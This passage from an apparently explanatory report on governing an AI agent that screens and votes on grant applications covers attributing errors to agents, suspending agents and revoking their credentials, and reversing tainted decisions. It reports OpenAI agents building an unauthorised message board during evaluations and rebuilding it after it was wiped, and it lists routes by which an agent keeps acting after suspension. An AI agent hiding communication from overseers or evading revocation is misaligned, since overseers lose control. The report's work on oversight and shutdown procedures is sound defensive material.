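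A board might also want to know when in a discussion opinions change. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses a design that could show this. Each participant talks with three AI agents over four cycles and records an opinion and a confidence level after each cycle. In one condition, all three agents oppose the participant throughout. In another, a single agent dissents at first and the others gradually join it. A board could ask for a quick private vote after the agent speaks and again after the members have replied.

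### Replaying a case with several agents

Attribution is harder when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the grants agent asks a specialist agent to check an applicant's accounts, then rejects the application, and the board later finds that the rejection was wrong. The specialist may have made a mistake in checking the accounts, or the grants agent may have made one itself, for example by misreading a correct reply.

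In a counterfactual replay, the board restores the case to the moment before one step, changes that step and runs the rest again. If correcting the accounts check turns the rejection into a recommendation to fund, the check affected the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that regenerates a step many times with the same model and measures how much the range of outcomes shifts. The software was tested on synthetic cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real institutional work is unknown.

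Many attribution tools have a language model read the log and judge which step was to blame, without rerunning the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want claims about cause to rest on a replay, or on a method that has been checked against replays.

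They also show that a replay can go wrong without anyone noticing. They saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, but the copies differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

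An auditor who ran application 481 five times and got the same result each time could therefore still be studying a different sequence of events from the one that took place. She first has to compare an unaltered replay with the original log. The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, so the practical harm may often be small, though a language model might react to them more than a fixed program did.

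Replay identifies a change that fixes the failure, which may not be the failure's earliest cause (*ReplayRCA*, 2026). On the grants board, having the officer overrule the agent would fix every wrong rejection, but that doesn't show that the officer introduced the errors.

### Dividing the effect with Shapley values

Changing one agent at a time can give misleading results when agents affect each other. Suppose the board replays a case that deserved to reach it 100 times with each combination of faulty and sound agents:

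| Screening agent | Accounts agent | Wrong rejections in 100 replays |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 10 |
| Faulty | Sound | 30 |
| Sound | Faulty | 20 |
| Faulty | Faulty | 80 |

The two faults together add 70 wrong rejections. When both agents are faulty, repairing only the screening agent removes 60 of these, and repairing only the accounts agent removes 50. The two figures sum to 110 rather than 70 because both include the wrong rejections that occur only when the faults are combined.

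The Shapley value avoids this double counting. It introduces the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

- If the screening fault comes first, it adds 20 and the accounts fault then adds 50.
- If the accounts fault comes first, it adds 10 and the screening fault then adds 60.

The screening agent's Shapley value is (20 + 60)/2 = 40, and the accounts agent's is (50 + 10)/2 = 30, which add up to 70. The Shapley–Shubik index applies the same calculation to votes, where each new voter adds either nothing or the whole result.

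Each additional agent doubles the number of combinations to test. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, which would take about two weeks to test one after another at 20 replays each and one minute per replay. Twenty agents have more than a million, which would take about 40 years. The usual solution is to sample some of the orders at random, which gives an estimate. With 100 random orders, 20 agents would need at most about 38,000 replays instead of 21 million.

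The result also depends on what the board substitutes as the sound agent. The previous model version, a different supplier's model and a human officer would each give different shares.

### Letting a model find the mistake

Replays require a lot of computing, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the mistake by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on general questions. Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. They judged this from the logs, without rerunning the systems.

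Labelling the failures took the annotators about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled these by discussion. Some of the "correct" answers are therefore agreed judgements, and a perfect score would mean matching those judgements.

A model named the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but its success rate of 14.2% was barely better than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing, averaged over the two types of log in the test.

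Later results are much better. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces how an error spread and judges which of up to four candidate repairs would have prevented the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), newer models instead read the logs directly. In the table, short logs have at most ten steps and long logs have up to 130.

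| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues: GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues: GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Liao and colleagues: GPT-4o with error map | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
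| Zheng and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues: Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Small gaps in the table mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages fit a test on about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log would move a score by more than three points. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a separate test of the newest models, in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 45.2% to 50.0% of 126 short logs.

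A current model identifies the right agent about two-thirds to four-fifths of the time, and the right step in half of short logs and a little over a third of long ones. This is accurate enough to help an auditor decide where to look first, but not to support a finding against a supplier or an employee. The methods are more reliable across many cases. Even with GPT-4o, all three original methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error in the long logs. The grants board could use them to decide which agent to examine after a bad round, and leave individual complaints to a person.

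Better records should help too, since *ReplayRCA* cites research in which full execution traces and reproducible environments improved attribution. Some of the remaining difficulty may be that a model's answers leave out information present in its internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they read the logs. For a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. A board that rents its model over the internet can't see this activity, so it could not use the method.

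### When there is no single cause

All these scores are based on the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) challenges that assumption. It compares several answers from a model with the views of several human experts, and finds that models do considerably better on this test than on Who&When. An auditor could ask for a ranked list of possible causes, with evidence for each, and expect more than one.

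Sometimes the fault lies in how agents interact. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 logs in which poor coordination and system design did as much harm as individual model errors. If the accounts agent reports a deficit in thousands and the grants agent reads it in single units, both may have followed their instructions correctly. The problem is harder to fix when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that such interactions can cause failures outside any one organisation's controls. For example, the grants board can inspect its own agent but not the one that filled in an applicant's form.

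#### Overdetermination

An outcome is overdetermined when more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. If five humans support an award and it would still pass if any one of them changed sides, no single vote is pivotal, although the votes together caused the result. The rejection of application 481 was also overdetermined, because either of its two valid grounds would have been enough. The agent's false claim about a missing report made no difference to the result, but the same error could lead to another applicant's rejection.

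Two mistakes in sequence raise the opposite problem, because correcting either one would have prevented the wrong decision. Suppose the agent wrongly recommends rejection and the officer confirms it without reading the form. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is the agent's, because it came first. This rule makes scores easy to calculate, but it would never attribute the decisive error to a reviewer who missed someone else's mistake, so an institution that used it would learn nothing about whether its human review worked.

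#### Correlated errors

A board that uses several agents to check each other gains less reliability when the agents make the same mistakes. If three agents are each wrong on 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong on only 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three run on the same model and fail on the same cases, the majority will be wrong on 10%, the same as a single agent.

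Chen and colleagues saw one sign of this. Before any interaction, agents built on the same model gave much more similar descriptions than humans did. Buying models from different vendors may help less than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues warn that even agreement between those models can reflect shared preferences. They also warn that a model used both to label a dataset and to audit it is checking its own labels.

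The board can check whether two agents share errors by counting the past cases that both got wrong. If each agent was wrong on 30 of 300 cases and their errors are independent, both should have been wrong on about three of the same cases. If both were wrong on the same 20, the second agent adds little protection.

Replays that change one agent at a time can also miss shared errors. If three agents with the same fault all recommend rejection, correcting one leaves a majority of two, so each agent appears to have had no effect. Shapley values would give each agent a third of the effect, which is arithmetically fair but hides the common source. The board should treat the shared model version as one component and replace it in all the agents at once in the replay, which it can do only if its records show which model version each agent used.

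#### Why a causal share does not settle who should answer

Suppose the board calculates that the faulty update caused 80% of a set of wrong rejections and the officer's hurried review caused 20%. These shares can help the board decide what to repair first and whether to claim money from the supplier, but they don't show who should have acted differently. The officer may have rushed because the board gave her too many cases, and the agent's log doesn't show who set her workload. The accountable person still has to explain the rejections, even if their share is zero.

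The shares also depend on the baseline the board chooses. The agent looks responsible for every error it made if the board compares it with a perfect screener, but it may appear to have prevented errors if the board compares it with a tired officer. A board that chose its baseline after a failure could shift much of the blame wherever it liked, so the board should write the baseline into the mandate before the round opens.

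## Withdrawing the agent's authority

The board can stop the agent before finding out what caused the wrong rejections. To do this, it needs someone with the power to stop the agent and a way to make the stop work everywhere the agent acts. The board also has to decide how much of the agent's authority to withdraw, because a small problem may not justify shutting down everything.

| Action | What changes | Example on the grants board |
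|---|---|---|
| Pause a task | The agent stops one kind of work for now | It screens nothing while the awards database is down |
| Narrow the mandate | The agent loses some permissions and keeps the rest | It may check deadlines and documents but no longer judges whether a project is weak |
| Replace the version | A different model runs in the same seat | The board restores MOD-1 after the faulty MOD-2 |
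| Retire the agent | The mandate and all credentials end for good | The grants programme closes |

Suspending the agent means pausing all its tasks at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats "suspended" and "retired" as separate states, and neither involves deleting the agent, so the audit records survive. Restoring an old version is also a version change, so the mandate requires the accountable person's written approval. She should check that the restored copy doesn't bring back permissions the board has since withdrawn.

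### A suspension procedure

The grants board could adopt these rules before the round opens:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may suspend the agent? | The accountable person or her deputy, for as long as necessary; the programme officer, for up to one working day |
| On what trigger? | Any suspected fault. Suspension is automatic if a model version has no written approval, if the officer overturns four rejections in a working week, or if the daily test on 20 old applications gives very different results |
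| What stops at once? | Screening, tool calls, messages to other agents, the agent's vote, and any rejection letters still waiting to go out |
| Who takes over pending cases? | The programme officer, who starts each one again from the application form |
| Who needs to know? | Within the hour: the chair, the technical staff and the supplier. The same day: the auditor and every outside firm that deals with the agent |
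| What does reinstatement require? | A written account of the fault, a successful test on old applications, and approval from the accountable person and one other board member |

Suspending an agent is deliberately easier than reinstating it, because a mistaken suspension wastes only some staff time. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. They also mention stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level fixed in advance so that nobody has to choose one during a crash.

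The board can estimate how well an automatic trigger would work. At the officer's usual rate of about one override a week, and if overrides occur independently, a rule that stops the agent after four overrides in one week would be triggered by chance about once in every eight rounds. During the faulty update, a careful officer would be expected to make about four overrides a week, which would give the rule a roughly 60% chance of stopping the agent within the first week.

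*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that what a suspension can still prevent depends on how far each operation has gone. If the agent has opened an application but recommended nothing, the officer can start again. If it has already asked an outside firm to check an applicant's accounts, cancelling the agent's credential does not cancel the request, so someone has to contact the firm. Nobody can recall documents that the firm has already received.

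The procedure is more complicated when the agent has a voting seat. An engineer who switched off SKAI, the AI director at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, would stop a member from voting whom presumably only the Government can remove. The grants board's rules should explicitly allow the accountable person to suspend the agent's vote, and should still require four votes to pass a motion during the suspension.

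An institution needs to explain the fault before it reinstates an agent, because removing a symptom may not be enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI wiped an unauthorised message board that its agents had been using during evaluations, and how the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. The grants board could restart one copy of its agent and check all of that copy's work for a week before restarting the other two.

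The board should also rehearse the procedure. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Suspending the agent for an hour before the round opens would show whether the deputy knows what to do and whether the grants database rejects the agent's requests.

### How many decisions a delay exposes

The number of decisions that a fault can affect depends on how fast the agent works and how long it takes to stop:

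> decisions exposed = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose that the faulty update went live before the board had any of the rules above. It starts work on the morning of day 21, and eight working days pass before the officer notices that something is wrong. The accountable person spends another day questioning the supplier and decides to suspend the agent on the morning of day 30. By then the three running copies have received their credentials for the day. The database fetches its list of cancelled credentials only at night, so the copies keep working until evening:

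> 24 × (8 + 1 + 1) = 240 applications

Making credentials expire sooner would help only a little. If they lasted one hour instead of an eight-hour working day, the agent would screen at most three more applications after the decision, instead of 24, and the total would fall from 240 to 219.

| Change | Days to notice | Days to decide | Time to take effect | Applications exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
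| None | 8 | 1 | 1 day | 240 |
| One-hour credentials | 8 | 1 | 1 hour | 219 |
| Officer can suspend at once | 8 | 0 | 1 day | 216 |
| Fault noticed after two days | 2 | 1 | 1 day | 96 |
| All three changes | 2 | 0 | 1 hour | 51 |

Noticing the fault sooner helps far more than anything else in the invented example, and probably in real cases too. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A delay that long would have covered most of the grants board's 50 days of screening.

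The board can also reduce the rate by having only one of the three copies run a new version for its first ten days. A fault in that version would then reach 80 applications instead of 240, but the officer would see only a third as many wrong rejections, so she might take longer to notice a pattern.

### How a credential stops working

The last term of the formula is small only if the withdrawal works. If the agent still has access that nobody knows about, it can keep acting indefinitely.

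A short-lived credential is the simplest protection, because the board only has to stop renewing it. Once it expires, any system that checks the expiry time will refuse the agent, even if that system hasn't received notice of the suspension. With hourly credentials, the board's server would issue 24 a day instead of three, a trivial increase. If that server failed, the agent would stop within an hour, which is inconvenient but safe.

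*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, sets out a standard that many systems use to cancel a credential before it expires. The software holding a token sends it to the server that issued it, and the server invalidates the token. Systems often issue a short-lived access token, which opens the database, and a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, so the agent may keep its access until the current access token expires. The server also returns the same success code for a token that was never valid, so a revocation request with a typing error can look successful.

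How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the database checks tokens. If it checks with the issuing server every time, it will refuse a revoked token immediately. Many databases instead check the token's signature and expiry date without contacting the server. API Evangelist (2026), a commentary site, explains that such a token works until it expires, even after someone has disabled the account. The signature proves that the server issued the token but can't show whether the token has since been revoked.

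A status list is a compromise between these methods. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a design in which each credential has a position in a long row of bits that show its current status. The issuer signs and publishes the row, and the database downloads it and looks up the credential. The list can mark a credential as suspended as well as invalid, which suits a board that expects to reinstate its agent. At two bits each, the round's 150 daily credentials would take up less than 40 bytes. The design supports caching and offline use, so a database with yesterday's copy will still accept a credential that the board cancelled this morning. In November 2026, the design was in final editing and not yet a finished standard.

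#### Signals between organisations

The issuer can also notify other systems as soon as it withdraws a credential. OpenID Shared Signals is a standard for sending such security events between organisations. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a design in which a revocation event destroys the agent's keys.

A revocation may not take effect even after it is delivered. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gateways, programs that allow or block an agent's tool calls. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four gateways. When the researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways, it still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so delivery appeared successful to the sender. However, that receiver's gateways let through 112 of the 225 test calls in every trial. With normal delivery, the gateways let none through.

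The 112 calls were those assigned to the four cut-off gateways, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. It does show that the sender can't detect the failure from an acknowledgement. The grants board should ask for confirmation from each system that enforces the suspension, then test that each one rejects the cancelled credential.

### What can keep running

Several other routes can survive a suspension:

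| Route | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cached permission | A search tool remembers that it approved the agent this morning | Make the tool check again at least every hour |
| Offline check | An outside firm verifies the agent's signature without contacting the board | Use credentials that expire within the hour |
| Sub-agent | The accounts agent still has a permission that the grants agent gave it | Make the permission expire no later than the grants agent's own |
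| Scheduled job | A nightly program orders accounts checks for the next day's applications | List every job in advance and refuse requests under a suspended mandate |
| Shared account | The agent has been logging in with the officer's password | Change the password, and give the agent its own login |

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why some of the usual signs that a revocation has worked are unreliable. A controller can receive confirmation that a task has been cancelled, revoke the agent's token and see its program exit, while a message already waiting in another system's queue still produces an effect. They propose a "fence" that blocks the effect at the place where it would happen. On the grants board, the database would refuse any new entry under the suspended mandate, whichever program sent it. In a small set of tests that they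 built themselves, actions already scheduled still went through when the task was only cancelled, but a fence stopped them. They also recommend recording an uncertain result as uncertain. If the outside firm doesn't reply, the board should not assume that the firm has stopped work.

Sub-agents also complicate withdrawal because more than one organisation or team may have authorised them. Suppose the ministry's fraud team also uses the accounts agent. If the board withdraws authority from everything below the grants agent, the fraud team loses a tool it was entitled to use. But if the accounts agent has passed work to another company's agent, a withdrawal limited to the board's own systems will not reach that agent.

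Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) propose in *VERA* that authority be withdrawn only from agents that have no other valid source of it. They tested this rule on records from 25 combinations of workflows and inputs, 13 of which included a shared agent. In 320 cases where a shared agent had another valid source, their rule always preserved its authority, while withdrawing everything downstream always removed it. These were controlled workflows, so the share of real systems with this problem is unknown. If the board and the fraud team both withdraw their grants on the same afternoon, software that assesses each withdrawal separately may find another valid grant each time and wrongly leave the accounts agent running.

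Another approach is to make a sub-agent's authority depend on regular proof that its parent is still active. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design for this, called heartbeat-bound credentials. When the parent's signals stop, its sub-agents lose their authority after a limited time. The board then does not have to find every sub-agent first, which may be impossible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that the person responsible for an agent may not know that it has created others.

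### Outsiders who have not been told

What the board's agent does after the suspension may still bind the board. Under the common law of agency, revocation ends the relationship between principal and agent, but outsiders can sometimes still rely on the agent's apparent authority, which is the authority they reasonably believe the agent has because of something the principal said or did. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, says that apparent authority can outlast actual authority. It ends when the outsider's belief is no longer reasonable, which the principal usually brings about by notifying the outsider.

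Suppose the grants agent has ordered accounts checks from the same firm throughout the round, and the board has always paid. The board suspends the agent on day 30 but doesn't tell the firm until day 33. If a scheduled job sends more orders in between, the firm has a good argument that the board must pay for them, because it had no reason to think anything had changed. A login that still worked would help the firm's case, although *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that a working key shows only what a program can technically do, not what legal authority it has.

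Courts developed these rules for human agents, and an AI agent has no legal personality. A court might therefore treat the orders as the board's own messages, sent through a tool, but the firm's argument would be much the same. Public bodies have some extra protection, because courts are generally reluctant to let apparent authority give them powers that their statutes withhold. That protection would not help the board if it had the power to order the checks.

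The notice to the firm should identify the agent and mandate and include the exact time of the suspension, instructions for unfinished orders and a person to contact. The board should ask for a reply, because publishing a status list may not count as notice to a firm that never checks it.

### Agents that outlive their purpose

The agents that most need to be withdrawn may be ones that everybody has forgotten. For example, someone might set up an agent to compile a weekly report and then move to another job. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, the agent stores the instruction but not the purpose, so it carries on after the report has stopped being useful. Nobody checks the agent because nothing goes wrong, and it keeps its access to the institution's data.

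They propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that the purpose requires, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews it. The grants board's entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and mandate | AGT-1, MAN-1 |
| Owner | The accountable person, by name |
| Purpose | Screen this round's applications so that the board reads only those that meet the criteria |
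| Permissions | Read applications and past awards; write recommendations; vote |
| Expiry | End of the round |
| Also stop | Three running copies, the nightly accounts job, and the permission given to the accounts agent |

The last row is an addition to their proposal and turns the register into a checklist for suspension. The register can't reveal an agent that nobody entered, so the board should compare it regularly with the logins on its systems and with its bills for AI services.

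The evidence on how many organisations can retire their agents comes from companies that sell solutions to the problem. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, published a survey commissioned by Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security (2026) reports that 52% had one for creating them. The survey also found unknown agents in 82% of organisations. An agent unknown to the security department can still have a manager's approval, although Rosenbacke and colleagues describe these agents as ones that nobody had approved.

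According to The Paypers, the survey took place online in January 2026 and drew on 418 IT and security professionals. Respondents described their own organisations, and nobody tested whether the 21% with a formal process for retiring agents could carry it out. Some organisations without a formal process may also be able to retire agents. In a second vendor survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran with the identity software company Strata, 18% were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. The percentages are rough, but the gap between creating and retiring agents is plausible, because somebody wants each new agent and few people benefit from removing an old one.

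### The cost of suspending

The grants board can manage without its agent during a suspension. At ten minutes per application, a person would need four hours to screen the 24 applications that arrive each day, or 20 hours for a week's suspension. Some of this would replace time the officer now spends checking the agent's rejections.

An office that handled 2,400 applications a day would need 400 hours of staff time, or 50 full-time staff, to screen them without the agent. If it had let those staff go when it bought the agent, its managers would be very reluctant to suspend the agent, and might let a fault continue while they waited for certainty. Such an office should keep an older, approved version of the agent ready to run and decide in advance which cases people will handle first. A backup built on the same model is less useful because it may share the fault. The office should also have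 people screen a small share of cases all year, so that some of them still know how.

Full suspension is often unnecessary when the board only suspects a fault. The board could let the agent continue screening while withholding every result. If there turns out to be no fault, the board releases the results after a short delay. If there is one, nobody has received a wrong rejection in the meantime. This works because a recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it. It would not work for an agent that makes payments, or for one that might be leaking confidential files.

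Suspending an agent could sometimes do more harm than the fault that prompted it. If a benefits office stopped its agent completely, people entitled to money would wait longer for it. The office could instead narrow the agent's mandate so that it still approves straightforward claims but sends every proposed refusal to a person. Some wrong approvals might get through, but for a short time that may be better than making every claimant wait longer.

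## Reversing decisions the agent took part in

Suspending the grants agent on day 30 prevents new errors, but the 180 rejections from the faulty update stay in force. If a court held that the agent could not lawfully vote, the board would also be left with awards that passed only because of that vote. To change these results, the board needs the legal power to reopen them and a way to repair their consequences.

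### Void and voidable decisions

A void decision has no legal effect from the start, while a voidable decision is valid until a court or another authorised body sets it aside. The standard example of a void decision is one taken by somebody with no power to take it, so the vote of an agent that could not lawfully be a member would probably be void. If the programme officer had the power to refuse applications, her confirmations of the 180 rejections were real decisions, and her reliance on a faulty recommendation only makes them voidable.

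The distinction matters less in practice than it seems to, because people usually have to treat even a void decision as valid until a court rules on it. The English judge Lord Radcliffe said in 1956 that an unlawful order "bears no brand of invalidity upon its forehead". A grant-holder, for example, cannot tell from her award letter that the fourth vote came from an invalid member.

A court may also leave an unlawful decision in place. In England, a claimant must normally ask for judicial review promptly and within three months. The court must usually refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. Since 2022, English courts have been able to delay annulling a decision or annul it only for the future, which lets people who relied on the decision keep what they have received.

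### When a body may reopen its own decision

Once a public body has made a final decision and told the people concerned, it normally has no further power over the case. Lawyers call such a body *functus officio*, meaning it has done its job. The rule protects applicants, because without it a board could award a grant in June and withdraw it in July because a new member disliked the project. The exceptions vary by country, but they often cover clerical slips, fraud, and cases where a statute allows the body to reconsider.

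Some courts go further when the first decision was seriously flawed. In one Australian case, a man named Bhardwaj wrote to an immigration tribunal to ask for a later hearing because he was ill. His letter did not reach the member deciding his case, so the tribunal ruled against him. It then heard him and ruled in his favour, and in 2002 the High Court of Australia upheld the second decision. The grants board could try a similar argument for an applicant whose form the faulty agent had misread, but an express power to reconsider would be safer.

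Withdrawing an award is harder than reopening a refusal, because the recipient may have relied on the award. Under Germany's law on administrative procedure, an authority may withdraw an unlawful decision even after the time for challenging it has passed. But a recipient who trusted the decision and has already spent the money it granted can usually keep the grant, unless she obtained it by deception or should obviously have known that it was unlawful. The authority normally has one year to act after learning the relevant facts.

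If its statute allows, the grants board could write similar terms into its rules and award letters before the round opens. These terms could let the board reconsider any result affected by an unapproved model version or an invalid vote, and could limit recovery from innocent grant-holders to money they have not yet spent.

Applicants may also have trouble finding the right court. US courts have reversed terminations of federal research grants, and one ordered the government to rescind terminations of humanities grants, but which court can hear a case depends on the type of claim. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that free speech claims can go to the ordinary federal trial courts, while contractual claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

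### Ratifying a defective vote

Companies can sometimes repair a defective decision by approving it again, which is called ratification. Under section 204 of Delaware's company law, the directors pass a resolution that identifies the defective act, its date and what was wrong with its authorisation. Shareholders must also approve the ratification if the original act needed their vote. The act then counts as valid from its original date. Anyone challenging the ratification generally has 120 days to do so. Under section 205, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can also validate a defective act.

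Delaware law allows only natural persons to be directors. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a board seat anyway, and the board approves a contract by four votes to three with the agent in the majority. Section 204 could validate the contract but not the agent's seat. The human directors would have to approve the contract with a valid quorum and majority, and if they were still split 3–3, the ratification would fail. In *Nguyen v. View* (2017), the Court of Chancery also refused to let a company use the section for an act that its majority shareholder had deliberately declined to approve. It is unclear whether a tied vote would count as such a refusal.

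Section 161 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 works automatically, without a new vote. It keeps the acts of a person acting as a director valid even if it later turns out that the appointment was defective, or that the director was disqualified or not entitled to vote. An AI agent would probably fall outside it, for three reasons:

- The section covers a "person". In UK statutes that normally includes companies and other bodies as well as humans, but software is none of these.
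- The defect must come to light afterwards. A board that knowingly appointed software could hardly claim to have discovered later that its director was not human.
- The House of Lords held in *Morris v Kanssen* (1946) that an earlier version of the rule covered flawed appointments but not people who had never really been appointed. A court could put the agent in the second group.

Neither section applies to a public grants board. English courts have an older doctrine that can protect the acts of someone who appears to hold a public office but whose appointment was invalid. They developed it for human officials when nobody had noticed the defect in their appointment, so a board that openly described its agent as software would do better to vote again than to rely on the doctrine.

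### A procedure for reversal

The grants board could deal with either problem in seven steps:

1. **Freeze the effects.** The accountable person stops unsent letters, unpaid instalments and public announcements. She also stops any automatic deletion of records, since the board now needs them as evidence.
2. **Find the affected cases.** For the faulty update, the board searches by model version and then follows any links to later cases. For an invalid vote, it needs each member's vote on every motion, because totals alone do not show which results depended on the agent.
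3. **Sort them by harm and reversibility.** An applicant whose staff contracts end next week comes before one who can wait until spring. Cases where money is about to leave the board also come early.
4. **Notify people.** The letter explains what went wrong, what the board is doing and when the applicant will hear. She should not have to apply again or prove that the fault affected her.
5. **Retake each decision with a fresh decision-maker.** This person works from the original form and criteria without seeing the agent's recommendation. The applicant may add evidence that the fault kept out.
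6. **Compensate.** The board repairs what the new decision leaves unrepaired, as far as its powers allow.
7. **Record the result.** The new decision gets its own identifier, such as DEC-1201, and a link to the one it replaces. The old record stays in the audit trail, marked as replaced.

The programme officer who confirmed the 180 rejections should not decide those cases again, because she would be judging her own work. Letters should also go to applicants whose result stays the same. Otherwise, someone who hears about the fault from a colleague will wonder whether the board has looked at her case.

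An independent check between steps can stop a mistake from spreading to later steps. Australia used one when it paid compensation in 2022 over Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme described below. Under Services Australia's *Implementation Plan for Settlement Distribution Scheme*, the agency first sorted people by eligibility, then told them their category and how to ask for a review, and only later calculated payments. An independent "Scheme Assurer" and the claimants' law firm confirmed that each step was complete before the next began. On the grants board, the auditor could confirm the list of 240 applications before anyone wrote to the applicants.

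### Compensating transactions

Database designers distinguish two ways to undo work. A rollback discards changes before anyone else has seen them. Once other people have acted on a change, the system can't roll it back and has to run a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the old one. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described how to use compensating transactions in a long series of steps. Each step has its own compensating step, and if the series fails partway through, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

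On the grants board, undoing an award might look like this:

| Original step | Compensating step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Record the award | Add a dated correction | Both entries |
| Sign the grant agreement | End the agreement | Contracts the grant-holder has made with others |
| Send the award letter | Send a second letter | She may have resigned from another job |
| Pay the first instalment | Recover unspent money | Whatever she has already spent |

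The reverse order matters because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If the board ended the grant agreement first, it could lose the clause that entitles it to recover the money.

Compensating steps can also fail or run twice. Suppose the board's software sends a rejected applicant £500 towards her costs, then crashes before recording the payment. When it restarts, it may pay her again. The board can prevent this by giving each compensating payment an identifier and having the bank's system refuse any payment whose identifier it has already processed.

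Some effects have no compensating step. Nobody can make a competitor forget a confidential research plan, or give a scientist back the year in which another team published the same result. It is therefore safer to take irreversible steps last. If the board holds all its rejection letters until screening ends on day 50, it can correct a fault found on day 30 before any applicant has acted on a wrong refusal. Applicants rejected in the first week would then wait almost ten weeks longer to hear, so the board might send clear refusals, such as those for missed deadlines, straight away.

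### If the agent's vote is void

Suppose the round is over and a court rules that the agent could not lawfully vote. The board removes the agent's vote from all 300 motions. The six humans had split 3–3 on 12 of them, and the agent had supported the award in seven of those 12, as in the earlier example.

| Human votes | Agent's vote | Motions | Result with the agent | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
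| Not tied | Either way | 288 | Follows the human votes | The same |
| 3–3 | For | 7 | Award passes 4–3 | Tie, so the award fails |
| 3–3 | Against | 5 | Award fails 3–4 | Tie, so the award still fails |

All 12 tied motions lose their majority, but only seven change from an award to a refusal. The threshold stays at four votes because four is also a majority of six.

The other 288 results are the same on human votes alone if each meeting had a quorum. All six humans must have been present for the 12 ties, but some may have missed other motions. Under the mandate, the agent doesn't count toward the quorum, so the secretary only has to check that enough humans took part in each vote.

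A disappointed applicant could still argue that the agent influenced the discussion on her motion. The board's best answer is that it was entitled to take the agent's advice, whether or not the agent could vote. An English court might also find that the outcome would very probably have been the same. That finding would be harder to support on a motion where one member had changed sides after reading the agent's advice.

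The board should vote again on all 12 awards, including the five that the agent opposed, because an invalid vote counted against those applicants too. If the law does not allow substitutes, the same six people have to vote, and they may well split 3–3 again. The chair can break the tie only if the board's rules give her a casting vote.

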